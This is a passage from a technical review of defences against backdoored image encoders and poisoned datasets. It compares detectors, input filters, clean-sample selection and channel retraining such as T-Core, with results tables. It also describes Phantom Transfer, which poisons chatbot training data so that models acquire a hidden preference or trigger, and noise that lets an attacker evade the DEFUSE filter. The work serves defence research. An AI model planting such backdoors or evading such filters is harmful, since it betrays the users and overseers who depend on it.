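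Jindal and colleagues tested the method on 40 backdoored models and ten clean ones. It flagged 38 of the backdoored models, and named the correct target class in 37 of them, but it also flagged one clean model. If real backdoors are rare, a false alarm rate near one in ten would make most alarms false, though ten clean models are too few to estimate the rate well.

The two-standard-deviation rule also depends on the number of classes. With $n$ classes, no score can lie more than $\sqrt{n-1}$ standard deviations above the average, so a classifier with four classes or fewer could never be flagged. With ten classes, as in the running example, the maximum is 3, only one above the threshold. CLIP-Inspector did worst on EuroSAT, a ten-class set of satellite images. Jindal and colleagues attribute this to classes that look alike, but the small number of classes may have contributed.

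To repair the model, the defender adds the reconstructed pattern to labelled clean images and retrains the small network. Across five attacks and ten datasets, this lowered the average attack success rate from 84.4% to 6.1% and left accuracy unchanged at about 81%. One of the five attacks was designed to evade CLIP-Inspector by making the model respond only to the exact trigger. This weakened the attack, which succeeded 64% of the time before the repair and 4% after.

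Scanning 50 classes took less than an hour on an A100 data-centre graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory. The time should grow in proportion to the number of classes, so 1,000 classes would take up to 20 hours. The search requires gradients back to the input image, but the repair changes only the small network. Jindal and colleagues also planted backdoors in CLIP's image encoder by fine-tuning all of CLIP, and the scan detected those too. They don't report repairing these backdoors, and retraining the small network might not be enough to remove them.

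Two other 2026 methods for language and vision-language models, LoRA-Patch and one that removes hijacked directions, also edit only the adapter. This suits a user who trusts the base model but downloaded the adapter from someone else. If the backdoor is in the base model, the edited adapter has to counteract it, and Luong and Chen's analysis suggests that a weak or badly aimed update may fail to. The edit may also not last, as *Suppression Is Not Erasure* found when it retrained edited adapters.

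### Filtering inputs instead of repairing the model

A filter leaves the backdoor in place and checks every input when the model is used. SCALE-UP multiplies an image's pixel values by several factors and checks whether the prediction stays the same. IBD-PSC scales up some of the model's weights instead. Both assume that scaling is less likely to change the prediction for a triggered image than for a clean one.

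The T-Core paper tests these two filters under transfer learning, and both did poorly. STRIP, which makes a similar assumption about predictions, also failed with a frozen encoder. If the encoder represents the trigger only weakly, the trigger may be strong enough to change the prediction but not to keep it stable when the image or the weights change.

Newer filters examine the encoder's features instead of the classifier's predictions. DeDe (Hou, Li and Yao, 2025) trains a decoder to rebuild an image from the suspect encoder's features and a partly masked copy of the image. If a trigger makes the encoder produce bird features for a picture of a truck, the rebuilt image should differ noticeably from the original.

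Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *DEFUSE*, use a large pretrained image generator for the same purpose. They fine-tune it to generate an image $\hat{x}$ from the suspect encoder's features of $x$, and compare the two with a trusted encoder $\phi$, DINOv2:

$$s(x)=\frac{\phi(x)\cdot\phi(\hat{x})}{\|\phi(x)\|\,\|\phi(\hat{x})\|}.$$

A low score means the original and the generated image show different things, and DEFUSE then rejects the input. Comparing pixels would be less reliable, because two pictures of the same kind of bird can differ in almost every pixel.

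The next table compares DeDe and DEFUSE in Chen and colleagues' ImageNet tests. Recall is the share of triggered images that the filter rejected, and precision is the share of rejected images that had a trigger. Filters that do no better than guessing have a precision of about 50% in this test, so roughly half the images must have had a trigger. If so, the share of clean images rejected is $R(1-P)/P$, where $R$ is recall and $P$ is precision.

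| Attack | DeDe: recall / precision | Clean images rejected | DEFUSE: recall / precision | Clean images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 69.2 / 61.0 | 44% | 93.4 / 84.3 | 17% |
| DRUPE | 38.1 / 74.1 | 13% | 80.2 / 84.7 | 14% |
| SSLBackdoor | 71.0 / 51.6 | 67% | 85.2 / 81.0 | 20% |
| CTRL | 96.2 / 50.6 | 94% | 75.5 / 77.0 | 23% |

DEFUSE is clearly better, but a filter that rejects one clean image in six would annoy most users. If only 1% of inputs had a BadEncoder trigger, about one in twenty rejected images would be an attack. A stricter threshold for rejection would reject fewer clean images but also catch fewer attacks. The comparison also puts DeDe at a disadvantage, because its original experiments used images of 64 by 64 pixels and this test used 224 by 224. Chen and colleagues suggest that the larger size made DeDe's reconstructions unreliable.

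DEFUSE can also replace a suspicious image with a generated one instead of rejecting it. Against BadCLIP, an attack on CLIP, this reduced the attack's success rate from 88.9% to zero, but the classifier labelled only 28.4% of the triggered images correctly. An attacker who knows the filter can add noise that makes the original and generated images look more alike to the trusted encoder. This noise reduced the AUROC, the chance that a triggered image looks more suspicious than a clean one, to 0.78. Adding random noise to the inputs brought it back to 0.90.

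*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same group, proposes a filter that can also correct features. It builds on the observation that large encoders trained separately tend to agree on which images are similar. The filter passes each input through the suspect encoder and two trusted ones, DINOv2 and SigLIP2. An additional network learns to tell whether the three sets of features come from the same image. Its negative examples pair the suspect encoder's features of one image with the trusted encoders' features of another, so training requires no triggered images. To correct features, the filter uses a second version of the network, which learns to remove noise from the suspect encoder's features with the trusted features as a guide.

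In tests with seven attacks on image encoders, the correction raised average accuracy on triggered images from 0.6% to 66.5% and reduced the attack success rate from 99.2% to 3.4%. Accuracy on clean images also rose slightly, to 77.5%. In a test with four reference encoders, Chen and colleagues let the attacker backdoor some of them too. With one poisoned reference, the attack success rate stayed at zero in three of four cases but reached 25.7% when that reference was SigLIP2. With both DINOv2 and SigLIP2 poisoned, it rose to 70.3%.

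A user who trusts DINOv2 and can run it on every input could more simply attach the head to DINOv2 and discard the suspect encoder. This would also avoid training the additional network, whose 12 layers of width 1,536 would have about 340 million weights in a standard design, roughly 30 times as many as a ResNet18. The Platonic Defense and DEFUSE are worth considering mainly when the suspect encoder can do something the trusted ones can't, perhaps because its provider trained it on specialised images.

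*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem because its filter needs no clean data, trusted model or training. The filter divides an image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches and covers them one at a time in random order, running the encoder after each step. A clean image's features should drift gradually as more patches are covered. A triggered image's features should barely change while the trigger still works, then jump once enough of the trigger is covered.

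To detect the jump, BackdoorIDS clusters the features, using a radius equal to the average distance between the first five sets multiplied by a constant. It rejects the image if the features fall into more than one cluster. Huang and colleagues report better detection than earlier filters across several kinds of encoder. However, a clean photograph of a small bird in an empty sky might also produce a jump when the bird disappears. The right value for the constant also differs between small encoders and large ones such as CLIP.

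BackdoorIDS uses the first three quarters of the masking sequence, so it runs the encoder about 190 times for each input. Classifying a million images would take about 190 million encoder runs, while a repair has to be done only once.

### Requirements and costs

In the last column, "derived" marks figures calculated from a paper's settings. Where the table has no published figures for a method, the column describes the main work involved.

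| Method | Clean data or model needed | Gradients needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | Labelled clean images | Whole network | One pruning and fine-tuning run |
| FT-SAM | Labelled clean images | Whole network | Two gradient computations per step |
| I-BAU | Labelled clean images | Whole network and input | A search for a pattern in every round |
| TSBD | Labelled clean images | Whole network | Unlearning, then fine-tuning |
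| LMR | Labelled clean images; ten were enough in two tests | Whole network | About 20 passes over the clean set; running time not reported |
| Neural Polarizer | A few labelled clean images | Back to the input; trains one added layer | A search for altered images during training |
| TSC, for encoders | 5% of the pretraining images, or a large public set | Whole network | 800 passes over the clean set (derived) |
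| SSL-Distillation | Clean images | Whole student encoder | Training a new encoder |
| MIMIC | Clean images, less than 5% of the training set | Whole student encoder | Training a new encoder from random weights |
| CLIP-Inspector | 1,000 unrelated images; labelled clean images for the repair | Back to the input; the repair trains a small network | Under an hour per 50 classes on an A100, plus a short repair |
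| DeDe | Unlabelled images | Decoder only | Training a decoder, then one reconstruction per input |
| DEFUSE | About 900,000 clean images (derived), an image generator and a trusted encoder | Part of the image generator | 30 generation steps per input |
| Platonic Defense | Clean images and two trusted encoders | Additional network only | Two more encoder runs per input, plus 20 correction steps |
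| BackdoorIDS | None | None | About 190 encoder runs per input (derived) |

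## Choosing samples that can be trusted

Most repairs need clean images, and a user who has only a suspect dataset must find them there. T-Core starts by picking a seed set of about 1% of the images in each class, then enlarges it to a clean subset of 10% or 20% of the dataset. Later stages use that subset to evaluate the encoder's channels and to begin retraining. Selecting clean images matters for dataset poisoning and same-trigger poisoning. If only the encoder is poisoned, all the user's images are clean and any of them can be used.

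### How clean the set has to be

*META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) measured how a few poisoned images in a supposedly clean set affect backdoor defenses. One detector, which examines the frequencies in an image, caught 99.95% of BadNets images when its 100 reference images were all clean, but only 3% when one of them was poisoned. I-BAU, the repair that searches for a trigger-like pattern, left an attack success rate of 13% on traffic signs when it had 1,000 clean images, and 82% when eight of the 1,000 were poisoned.

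Checking the images by eye is not reliable enough either. Zeng and colleagues hired 48 people from three data-labelling companies and gave each a set of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, of which 10% were poisoned. People missed 11% of the poisoned images when the attack had changed both the image and the label, and more than 86% when it had changed only the image. They also rejected 9% of the clean images. At these rates, a set approved by people would still be about 1.3% poisoned in the first case and 9.5% in the second. However, CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and people might do better with larger photographs.

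### Topological invariance sifting

T-Core's method for choosing the seed set is called topological invariance sifting. Zhang and colleagues look for images that keep their place among the other images as the network processes them. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a head on the whole suspect dataset with the encoder frozen. Record each image's features at three points: the encoder's output and the outputs of the head's first two layers.
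2. Cluster the images of each class separately at each point, and keep only those that lie in the largest cluster all three times.
3. For each image that is left, find its 50 nearest neighbours at each point. Count the neighbours that appear in all three lists and have the same label as the image.
4. Keep the images with the highest counts, up to 1% of the class.

If $N_l(x)$ is the set of 50 nearest neighbours of image $x$ at point $l$, and $D_k$ is the set of images labelled as class $k$, the count in step 3 is

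$$c(x)=\big|N_1(x)\cap N_2(x)\cap N_3(x)\cap D_k\big|.$$

Step 2 uses DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in crowded regions and treats isolated points as noise. Unlike Activation Clustering, which always divides a class into two groups, DBSCAN finds as many groups as the data contain. DBSCAN requires two settings, the maximum distance between neighboring points and the minimum number of points in a crowded region, but Zhang and colleagues state neither. If the distance is too large, the whole class forms one cluster and step 2 removes nothing.

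In the CIFAR-10 example, 6,250 images are labeled "bird" and 1,250 of them are poisoned. The method keeps 62. A random choice of 62 would include about 12 poisoned images, and the chance of including none is about one in a million.

An image of a truck with a patch and the label "bird" should do badly in step 3. At the encoder's output it probably still lies near other trucks, which don't count because they have a different label. The head then moves it towards the birds, so its neighbours change. A typical bird image has other birds around it at all three points.

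However, poisoned images can also be neighbours of one another. If a patch gives all 1,250 poisoned images similar features, each might have 50 poisoned neighbours at every point, all labelled "bird", and so get a perfect count. Step 2 has to remove such a group before step 3 begins. Zhang and colleagues report results only for the two steps together, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

Step 2 assumes that clean images outnumber poisoned ones in every class, but it also needs the largest cluster in each class to be clean. If the 5,000 clean bird images fell into five clusters of 1,000, a single cluster of 1,250 poisoned images would be the largest.

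The assumption is also easier to break in a small class. Classes in GTSRB, the traffic-sign dataset, have between 210 and 2,250 training images. The main dataset-poisoning tests targeted a speed-limit sign with 2,250 images. An attacker who targeted a class with 210 images could outnumber them with 211 poisoned ones, about 0.5% of the dataset.

### META-SIFT, the main rival

META-SIFT also selects clean images, but it starts from prediction errors instead of neighbours. A model that has learned only from clean images should do badly on poisoned ones, since it has never seen a truck with the label "bird". Zeng and colleagues therefore look for the division of the dataset $D$ into a training part $B$ and a remainder that makes the loss on the remainder as large as possible:

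$$\max_B \sum_{z\in D\setminus B}\ell\big(\theta^*(B),z\big),\qquad \theta^*(B)=\arg\min_\theta\sum_{z\in B}\ell(\theta,z).$$

Here $z$ is an image with its label, and $\theta^*(B)$ is the model trained on $B$. The training part must contain the same number of images from each class, and at least as many images in total as we expect to be clean. If this works, the poisoned images end up in the remainder.

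Trying every division would take far too long, so META-SIFT gives each image a weight between 0 and 1. A small network computes the weight from the image's loss. The model trains on all the data for one pass, and during a second pass the program updates the model and the weighting network in turn. The procedure runs several times, and each run scores a randomly cropped, rotated and blurred copy of every image. META-SIFT then averages each image's weights and keeps the images with the highest averages in each class.

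Zeng and colleagues used their method to select 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 under each of twelve attacks. None of the selected images was poisoned, even though some of the attacks poisoned a third of the target class. The method also selected no poisoned images under nine attacks on each of three ten-class subsets of ImageNet. In these tests, the researchers trained the whole model, which a user on a small budget can't do.

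### The comparison with a frozen encoder

Zhang and colleagues tested seed selection on five datasets, with nine attacks on each and poison rates of 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% of the target class. T-Core's seed set contained no poison in 212 of the 225 cases. The researchers compared it with META-SIFT and with four methods designed to find poison: Spectral Signatures, SPECTRE, and the input filters IBD-PSC and SCALE-UP. For these four, they kept the 1% of images that looked least suspicious.

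The table shows how many of the chosen images in the target class were poisoned when the poison rate was 20%. The random column gives the number expected from a random choice, and "TIS" is topological invariance sifting.

| Dataset and attack | Images chosen | Random | IBD-PSC | SCALE-UP | Spectral Signatures | SPECTRE | META-SIFT | TIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Blended | 62 | 12 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
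| CIFAR-10, SIG | 50 | 10 | 14 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 34 | 0 |
| GTSRB, BadNets | 28 | 6 | 1 | 28 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| GTSRB, Blended | 28 | 6 | 0 | 28 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| GTSRB, WaNet | 28 | 6 | 11 | 28 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE are surprisingly good at choosing clean images. When used to detect Blended poison on CIFAR-10, they missed much of it and discarded more than a third of the clean images, but their 62 least suspicious images were all clean. This is the best evidence that choosing a few clean images is easier than finding all the poison, because the same scores worked only for the first task. Part of T-Core's success therefore comes from doing the easier task. The older methods are still less dependable than T-Core. At a poison rate of 30% on the same dataset, SPECTRE chose 11 poisoned images out of 71, while T-Core still chose none.

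Under full training, where networks learn poisoned images first, finding some of the poison might be the easier task.

In all three cases, every sample SCALE-UP chose on GTSRB was poisoned. Perhaps its ranking is reversed in this setting, because a trigger that the frozen encoder represents only weakly stops working when the pixel values change. Or perhaps many images had the same score and the tie-breaking happened to favour the poisoned ones.

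META-SIFT did worse than a random choice on two of the five rows. With Blended on CIFAR-10 at a poison rate of 30%, 68 of the 71 images it selected were poisoned. The most likely reason for the gap between the two papers is that Zhang and colleagues ran META-SIFT under transfer learning. The method gives low weights to images with a high loss, so it favours images the model has learned well. An image poisoned by SIG shows a real bird and has the correct label, with a pattern added. A head on a pretrained encoder can fit such an image easily, and the pattern may make it easier still. Zeng and colleagues had already found that attacks that leave labels unchanged are harder for their method. On GTSRB, its precision against these attacks stayed high only up to about 2,000 selected images.

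Both methods had trouble with SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits. Its photographs often show parts of the neighbouring digits, so an image labelled "2" may also contain a 7. Zhang and colleagues attribute T-Core's somewhat higher number of errors on SVHN to this, because it leaves fewer images that are typical of their class. With SIG at a poison rate of 20%, six of T-Core's roughly 105 seeds for the target class were poisoned, compared with about 21 for a random choice. Zhang and colleagues also report that META-SIFT failed on SVHN, especially against same-trigger poisoning. Zeng and colleagues had not tested it there.

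Some of the 225 cases are easier than others. STL-10 has only 500 labelled training images per class, so the method chooses just five to seven from the target class. A random choice of that size would be free of poison in about 31% of the STL-10 cases. The five poison rates for each attack are variations on a single experiment, so 212 successes out of 225 is weaker evidence than 212 separate successes. Even so, chance can't explain the clean choices on CIFAR-10 or GTSRB.

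### Growing the seed set

The seeds are too few to train an accurate classifier, and they are the most typical images in each class. Seed expansion adds more varied images using confusion training, which failed as a detector. Each round trains a new head on the suspect data. Confusion training then gives the trusted images random labels to make the head forget everything except the trigger. The program computes the loss of every image not yet trusted and adds the 5% with the highest loss to the trusted set.

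With a frozen encoder, the head relearns many true labels, so the low-loss end of the ranking mixes clean and poisoned samples. Relearning can make a clean bird look like poison, but it doesn't raise the loss of a poisoned truck whose patch the head still connects with "bird". The high-loss end therefore stays mostly clean, and seed expansion can ignore the mixture that the detector had to separate.

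In ordinary training, an image with a high loss may be wrongly labelled. Zeng and colleagues tried training for five epochs and trusting the images with the highest loss. On CIFAR-10 images with randomly changed labels, this selected about four and a half times as many wrongly labelled images as random selection did. Confusion training helps exclude only images whose trigger keeps their loss low. Accidentally mislabelled images have no trigger, so seed expansion may gather them too. Zhang and colleagues did not test it on data with such errors.

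The same reasoning suggests that seed expansion should do worst against triggers the head barely learns. With such a trigger, a warped truck labelled "bird" gets a high loss, like any other mislabelled truck. WaNet fits this description, since its backdoor succeeds on fewer than 10% of images even without a defence.

If each round adds 5% of the remaining images, the trusted share of the dataset after $n$ rounds is

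$$1-0.99\times0.95^n.$$

It passes 10% after two rounds, 20% after five and 50% after 14. Each round depends on the previous ones, because a poisoned image that enters the trusted set gets a random label in the next round of confusion training. This weakens the link between the trigger and the target class, which could raise the loss of the other poisoned images and let more of them in.

### Contamination as the trusted set grows

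When the trusted set grows to half the dataset, Zhang and colleagues' counts show that poisoned images make up more than 1% of it in 11 of the 35 combinations of dataset and attack, including all seven attacks on STL-10. With BadNets on STL-10, 82 of 2,500 trusted images were poisoned (3.3%), and with WaNet on CIFAR-10, 387 of 25,000 were (1.5%). The paper says the share stays below 1% even at this size, but that is true only as an average, since the share is about 0.5% when all 35 trusted sets are pooled.

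The next table shows how the number of poisoned images rises in six of these tests. All six used dataset poisoning at a rate of 20% of the target class. The last column gives the number expected if the trusted half of the dataset were chosen at random.

| Dataset and attack | Poisoned images in the dataset | Trusted set: 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | Random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 1,250 | 1 | 4 | 13 | 32 | 625 |
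| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 1,250 | 0 | 0 | 115 | 387 | 625 |
| STL-10, BadNets | 125 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 82 | 62 |
| STL-10, SIG | 100 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 75 | 50 |
| SVHN, SIG | 2,117 | 7 | 11 | 29 | 83 | 1,058 |
| ImageNet subset, WaNet | 325 | 2 | 7 | 13 | 119 | 162 |

On STL-10, the 50% set contained more poison than a random half would have. This is hard to see in the percentages because they are calculated over the whole trusted set, while all the poisoned images have the same label. If the ten classes had equal shares of the trusted set, the STL-10 target class would have 250 trusted images, and the 82 poisoned ones would make up 33% of it, compared with 20% of the class before selection.

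Smaller trusted sets are much cleaner. At 20% of the dataset, the worst of the 35 cases is WaNet on the ImageNet subset, with seven poisoned images among 2,012, or 0.35%. A random choice would have included 65. At 10%, WaNet is again the worst, with two poisoned images among 1,006. At 50%, WaNet also has the most poisoned images on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and the ImageNet subset, which fits the idea that barely learned triggers look like labelling errors.

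It is not clear whether T-Core uses a size of 10% or 20%. Zhang and colleagues give 10% in their algorithm description and list of settings, but adopt 20% as the default after presenting these counts. The choice makes little difference to contamination in these tests, but anyone reproducing the method would need to know which is correct. Using 30% or more is clearly riskier, especially with a small dataset.

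### Text without classes or a clean majority

Zhang and colleagues did not test T-Core on text. The same selection could be tried on a sentence classifier whose backdoor trigger is an odd word, because its classes and features are much like an image classifier's. Applying it to chatbot training data would be harder.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) poisoned such data without using any suspicious words. They told a language model to love a particular person, country or religion and to give short answers to everyday requests. They then deleted every answer that seemed to refer to that subject. In one of the remaining samples, the question is what 15 degrees Celsius is in Fahrenheit and the answer is "59°". Other models trained on the remaining samples still began to name the subject as their favourite.

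Eleven methods of cleaning the data failed to stop the attack reliably. A language model given the attack's exact method and subject flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned samples. The next table covers three defences that the T-Core paper also tests on images. It shows how often, in per cent, GPT-4.1 mini named the attacker's subject after training on the filtered data. In the control, Draganov and colleagues removed 10% of the samples at random.

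| Subject | Control | Activation Clustering | Spectral Signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66 | 56 | 72 | 56 |
| Ronald Reagan | 78 | 64 | 78 | 82 |
| Stalin | 59 | 49 | 65 | 57 |
| United Kingdom | 36 | 30 | 36 | 36 |

These results don't directly refute selecting clean samples, because every sample in the main experiments was poisoned. Draganov and colleagues also made a backdoor version, in which mentioning Reagan makes the model favour Catholicism. Half of its 50,000 training samples were poisoned, so clean samples were still not in the majority. Filtering with a language model and paraphrasing every answer both failed against it. The three defences in the table also used features from a separate sentence encoder, whereas T-Core uses features from the model the user is adapting.

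The experiments suggest that T-Core's selection would be difficult to transfer to open-ended requests, because its clustering and its count of neighbours both work within a class, and these requests have no classes. A single answer may also contain too little information to show whether it is poisoned. Draganov and colleagues trained a classifier on known examples of clean data and the four kinds of poison. It chose the right one of these five categories about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Removing everything it didn't label as clean stopped the attack for Stalin but not for the other three subjects.

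Selecting a trusted set that is cleaner than the original data might weaken this attack, even if the set still contains some poisoned samples. In tests with different mixtures of clean and poisoned samples, the attack's strength depended on the proportion of poisoned samples, not their number. But for I-BAU on traffic signs, eight poisoned images in 1,000 were already too many.

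## Choosing channels that can be trusted and retraining the rest

Training on a clean subset avoids poisoned images, but a poisoned encoder can still pass its backdoor on to a head trained only on clean images. T-Core's second stage therefore uses the clean subset to choose which encoder channels to keep. Its third stage resets the other channels and trains them together with a new head, while gradually adding more images to the trusted set.

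### Unlearning and recovery

A ResNet18 has 4,800 convolutional channels, and each passes its output to a normalisation layer. If $z_k$ is the output of channel $k$, the normalisation layer computes

$$\gamma_k\,\frac{z_k-\mu_k}{s_k}+\beta_k,$$

where $\mu_k$ and $s_k$ are the average and standard deviation of the channel's output, and $\gamma_k$ and $\beta_k$ are a scale and a shift that the network learns. The scales and shifts of all channels, written $\theta_{\text{norm}}$, come to 9,600 numbers, or less than 0.1% of the encoder's weights.

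T-Core starts with a head trained on the whole suspect dataset $D$. It freezes this head and all the convolutional weights, then changes only the scales and shifts to make the classifier worse:

$$\max_{\theta_{\text{norm}}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\;\ell\big(h(x),y\big).$$

This unlearning stops when the accuracy on the training images drops below 20%.

Next, T-Core multiplies the weights of each channel by a mask value $m_k$, which starts at 1. It trains only the mask, using the clean subset $D_{\text{sub}}$, to restore the lost accuracy:

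$$\min_{m}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{sub}}}\;\ell\big(f(g(x;\,m\odot\hat\theta);\phi),\,y\big),\qquad 0\le m_k\le 1.$$

Here $\hat\theta$ stands for the encoder's weights after unlearning, and $m\odot\hat\theta$ for those weights with the mask applied. After 120 epochs, T-Core labels the 10% of channels in each layer with the lowest mask values as untrusted. It then restores the encoder's original weights to undo the damage from unlearning, and replaces the weights of the untrusted channels with random ones. In a ResNet18, that means about 480 channels with roughly 1.1 million weights.

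Anyone reproducing this should keep $\mu_k$ and $s_k$ fixed while training the mask. If the normalisation layer recomputes them from each batch, halving a channel's output also halves its average and standard deviation, so normalisation cancels almost all of the mask's effect.

Vision transformers have no convolutional channels, so Zhang and colleagues treat each row of a linear layer's weight matrix as a channel. A 1,536 by 512 matrix then has 1,536 channels of 512 weights each.

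*Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) had already proposed a very similar method, RNP, which the T-Core paper does not cite. RNP also unlearns and then recovers with a mask over channels, but it unlearns using only clean images and changes every weight in the network, which a small budget rules out. After recovery, it deletes the channels with low mask values and needs no retraining. With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, RNP lowered the average success rate of twelve attacks from 96.3% to 5.0%, and accuracy fell from 93.5% to 92.2%.

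### What a low mask value means

The clean subset contains no triggers, so a channel that serves only the backdoor can't help the damaged network classify it. Recovery should therefore keep the channels that recognise wings and wheels and turn the others down. The gradient for a channel's mask value shows what training actually responds to:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_k}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{sub}}}\sum_p \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial (m_k z_{k,p})}\,z_{k,p}.$$

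The sum runs over the positions $p$ in the image. If turning the channel down would reduce the loss on clean images, $m_k$ falls. If turning it up would help, $m_k$ stays at 1, its upper limit. A low value is evidence that the channel was harming the damaged network. A high value means only that turning the channel down did not help during recovery. This is a weaker conclusion than that of Zhang and colleagues, who take a high value to mean that the channel is correlated with the clean task.

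RNP's experiments suggest why backdoor channels would harm a damaged network. As with LMR, the damaged network tends to assign clean images to the attacker's target class. The channels that push towards this class are then a major source of error, so the recovery step weakens them. This requires unlearning first. When Li and colleagues trained the mask without it, BadNets still succeeded on 100% of triggered images, presumably because the intact network already classified clean images well and the mask had little to correct. Deleting channels after unlearning, but without the recovery step, removed the backdoor but lowered accuracy from 93% to 41%.

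T-Core changes much less of the network during unlearning, so it may not have the same effect. If the activation function blocks a channel on every clean image and lets it through only when the trigger appears, the channel's gradient on clean images is zero. Its mask value therefore stays at 1, and T-Core treats it as fully trusted. Unlearning can expose such a channel by raising its shift $\beta_k$ until clean images also activate it, but this isn't guaranteed. Zhang and colleagues don't report whether their damaged classifiers favour the target class.

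The ranking can also fail when a backdoor uses the same channels as the clean task, since recovery tends to keep them. This may be why RNP did worse on CIFAR-10 when fewer training images were poisoned. It removed a BadNets backdoor and kept 92% accuracy when 5,000 of the 50,000 images were poisoned, but removing the backdoor left 56% accuracy when only 250 were poisoned. Li and colleagues suggest that the backdoor was harder to separate from the clean channels in the second case. RNP also lost accuracy on small networks, with a drop of 8 to 12 points on EfficientNet-B0, which is designed for weak devices.

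T-Core makes up for a rough ranking by marking many channels as untrusted. It always marks 10% of them, even in an encoder with no backdoor, whereas RNP deleted between 28 and 155 channels, or at most 3%, in its twelve main CIFAR-10 tests. Marking more channels makes T-Core more likely to include the harmful ones, but it also removes useful ones. For BadNets, RNP's accuracy was 92.2% after deleting 41 channels and 86.9% after deleting 178.

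### Comparison with distillation

Zhang and colleagues compared channel filtering with SSL-Distillation, which trains a new encoder to imitate the suspect one on clean images. They poisoned only the encoder in these tests. T-Core used a clean 20% of the downstream dataset, and SSL-Distillation used either the same images or an equal number of clean pretraining images.

They tested two versions of T-Core's filtering. One deletes the distrusted channels and trains only a new head, while the other resets those channels and trains them along with the head. Each table cell shows clean accuracy and attack success rate in per cent.

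| Attack, pretraining data → user's task | No defence | Distillation, pretraining images | Distillation, user's images | T-Core, head only | T-Core, head and reset channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, CIFAR-10 → GTSRB | 80.8 / 99.6 | 68.1 / 1.5 | 69.3 / 1.6 | 63.7 / 1.1 | 90.1 / 0.4 |
| BadEncoder, CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 65.4 / 97.6 | 66.7 / 10.4 | 71.8 / 32.3 | 64.6 / 3.5 | 92.2 / 2.8 |
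| BadEncoder, STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | 70.6 / 98.9 | 50.3 / 13.1 | 51.8 / 12.3 | 61.1 / 1.4 | 66.6 / 2.9 |
| DRUPE, CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 73.0 / 92.7 | 65.7 / 57.7 | 72.8 / 50.1 | 74.1 / 5.2 | 92.2 / 2.8 |
| DRUPE, STL-10 → GTSRB | 65.1 / 85.0 | 51.0 / 1.6 | 53.7 / 0.7 | 52.6 / 4.0 | 85.9 / 1.0 |
| CTRL, CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10 | 75.3 / 44.9 | – | 62.4 / 1.7 | 50.8 / 2.5 | 62.4 / 0.7 |
| CorruptEncoder, ImageNet → ImageNet subset | 82.4 / 58.5 | – | 69.6 / 4.7 | 63.6 / 2.6 | 84.5 / 0.4 |

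In the BadEncoder test on traffic signs, both versions of T-Core removed a backdoor that had succeeded 99.63% of the time. A model with 63.70% accuracy on 43 classes would show an attack success rate of about 0.9% from evenly spread errors alone, so the measured 1.12% suggests that little or none of the backdoor survived.

Retraining the channels as well raised accuracy from 80.77% to 90.07% and left an attack success rate of 0.43%. The accuracy gain probably came from adapting the encoder to traffic signs rather than from removing the backdoor, since T-Core retrained about a tenth of the encoder while the undefended classifier trained only its head. A clean encoder would probably gain from the same treatment. Accuracy rose above the undefended level in 13 of the 17 tests. The clearest exception is CTRL on CIFAR-10, where the encoder had been pretrained on the same kind of images as the user's,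 so adapting it helped less.

The head-only version is a fairer comparison with distillation, because both then train a head on a finished encoder. With the user's images, T-Core was more accurate in nine of the 17 tests and distillation in eight. T-Core's advantage was in security, most of all on SVHN. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the stray digits in SVHN's photographs. Distillation copies all the encoder's features, including those that respond to irrelevant parts of the image, whereas the mask favours features that help tell the main digits apart.

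*Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* (2024), the paper behind SSL-Distillation, reports more consistent success in tests of BadEncoder with different trigger sizes, network designs and pretraining algorithms. The small clean sets in the T-Core comparison may have contributed to the difference, since 20% of STL-10's labelled training set is only 1,000 images to train a whole encoder.

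The two SVHN rows for CIFAR-10 encoders list the same result, 92.20 / 2.82 before rounding, for two different attacks. Two separate runs are very unlikely to match to the last digit on both measures, so one entry is probably a copying error.

A more important gap is that Zhang and colleagues report no test with randomly chosen channels. Training 1.1 million weights on clean data could disrupt a backdoor whichever channels they belong to, as full fine-tuning sometimes does. CLP's failure suggests that the choice matters, because deleting channels by their spectral norm lowered both accuracy and attack success. However, T-Core's head-only version also lost 17 points of accuracy on traffic signs. Resetting a random 10% of each layer would show how much of the result comes from the mask.

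### Growing the training set

The third stage, bootstrapped retraining, begins with the clean subset and a new head. It trains the head and the reset channels and keeps the trusted channels fixed. This updates far fewer weights than full fine-tuning, but the reset channels lie in every layer, so gradients still have to pass back through the whole encoder.

The trusted set grows by three rules in turn:

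1. **Lowest loss in each class.** After training on the trusted set for a number of epochs, T-Core adds the 2% of the remaining images in each class that have the lowest loss. It does this ten times.
2. **Lowest loss overall.** For the next ten rounds, it adds the 2% with the lowest loss among all remaining images, whatever their class.
3. **Smallest drop in loss.** T-Core copies the current model $h$ and trains the copy $h'$ on the remaining images for one epoch. For each of these images, it computes the drop
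$$\Delta(x,y)=\ell\big(h(x),y\big)-\ell\big(h'(x),y\big)$$
and adds the 5% with the smallest values. It repeats this until the trusted set contains 90% of the dataset.

If the trusted set starts at 10% of the dataset and each percentage refers to the images still outside it, the two lowest-loss rules bring it to about 40%. The loss-drop rule then takes 35 rounds to bring it to 90%, adding half of the dataset.

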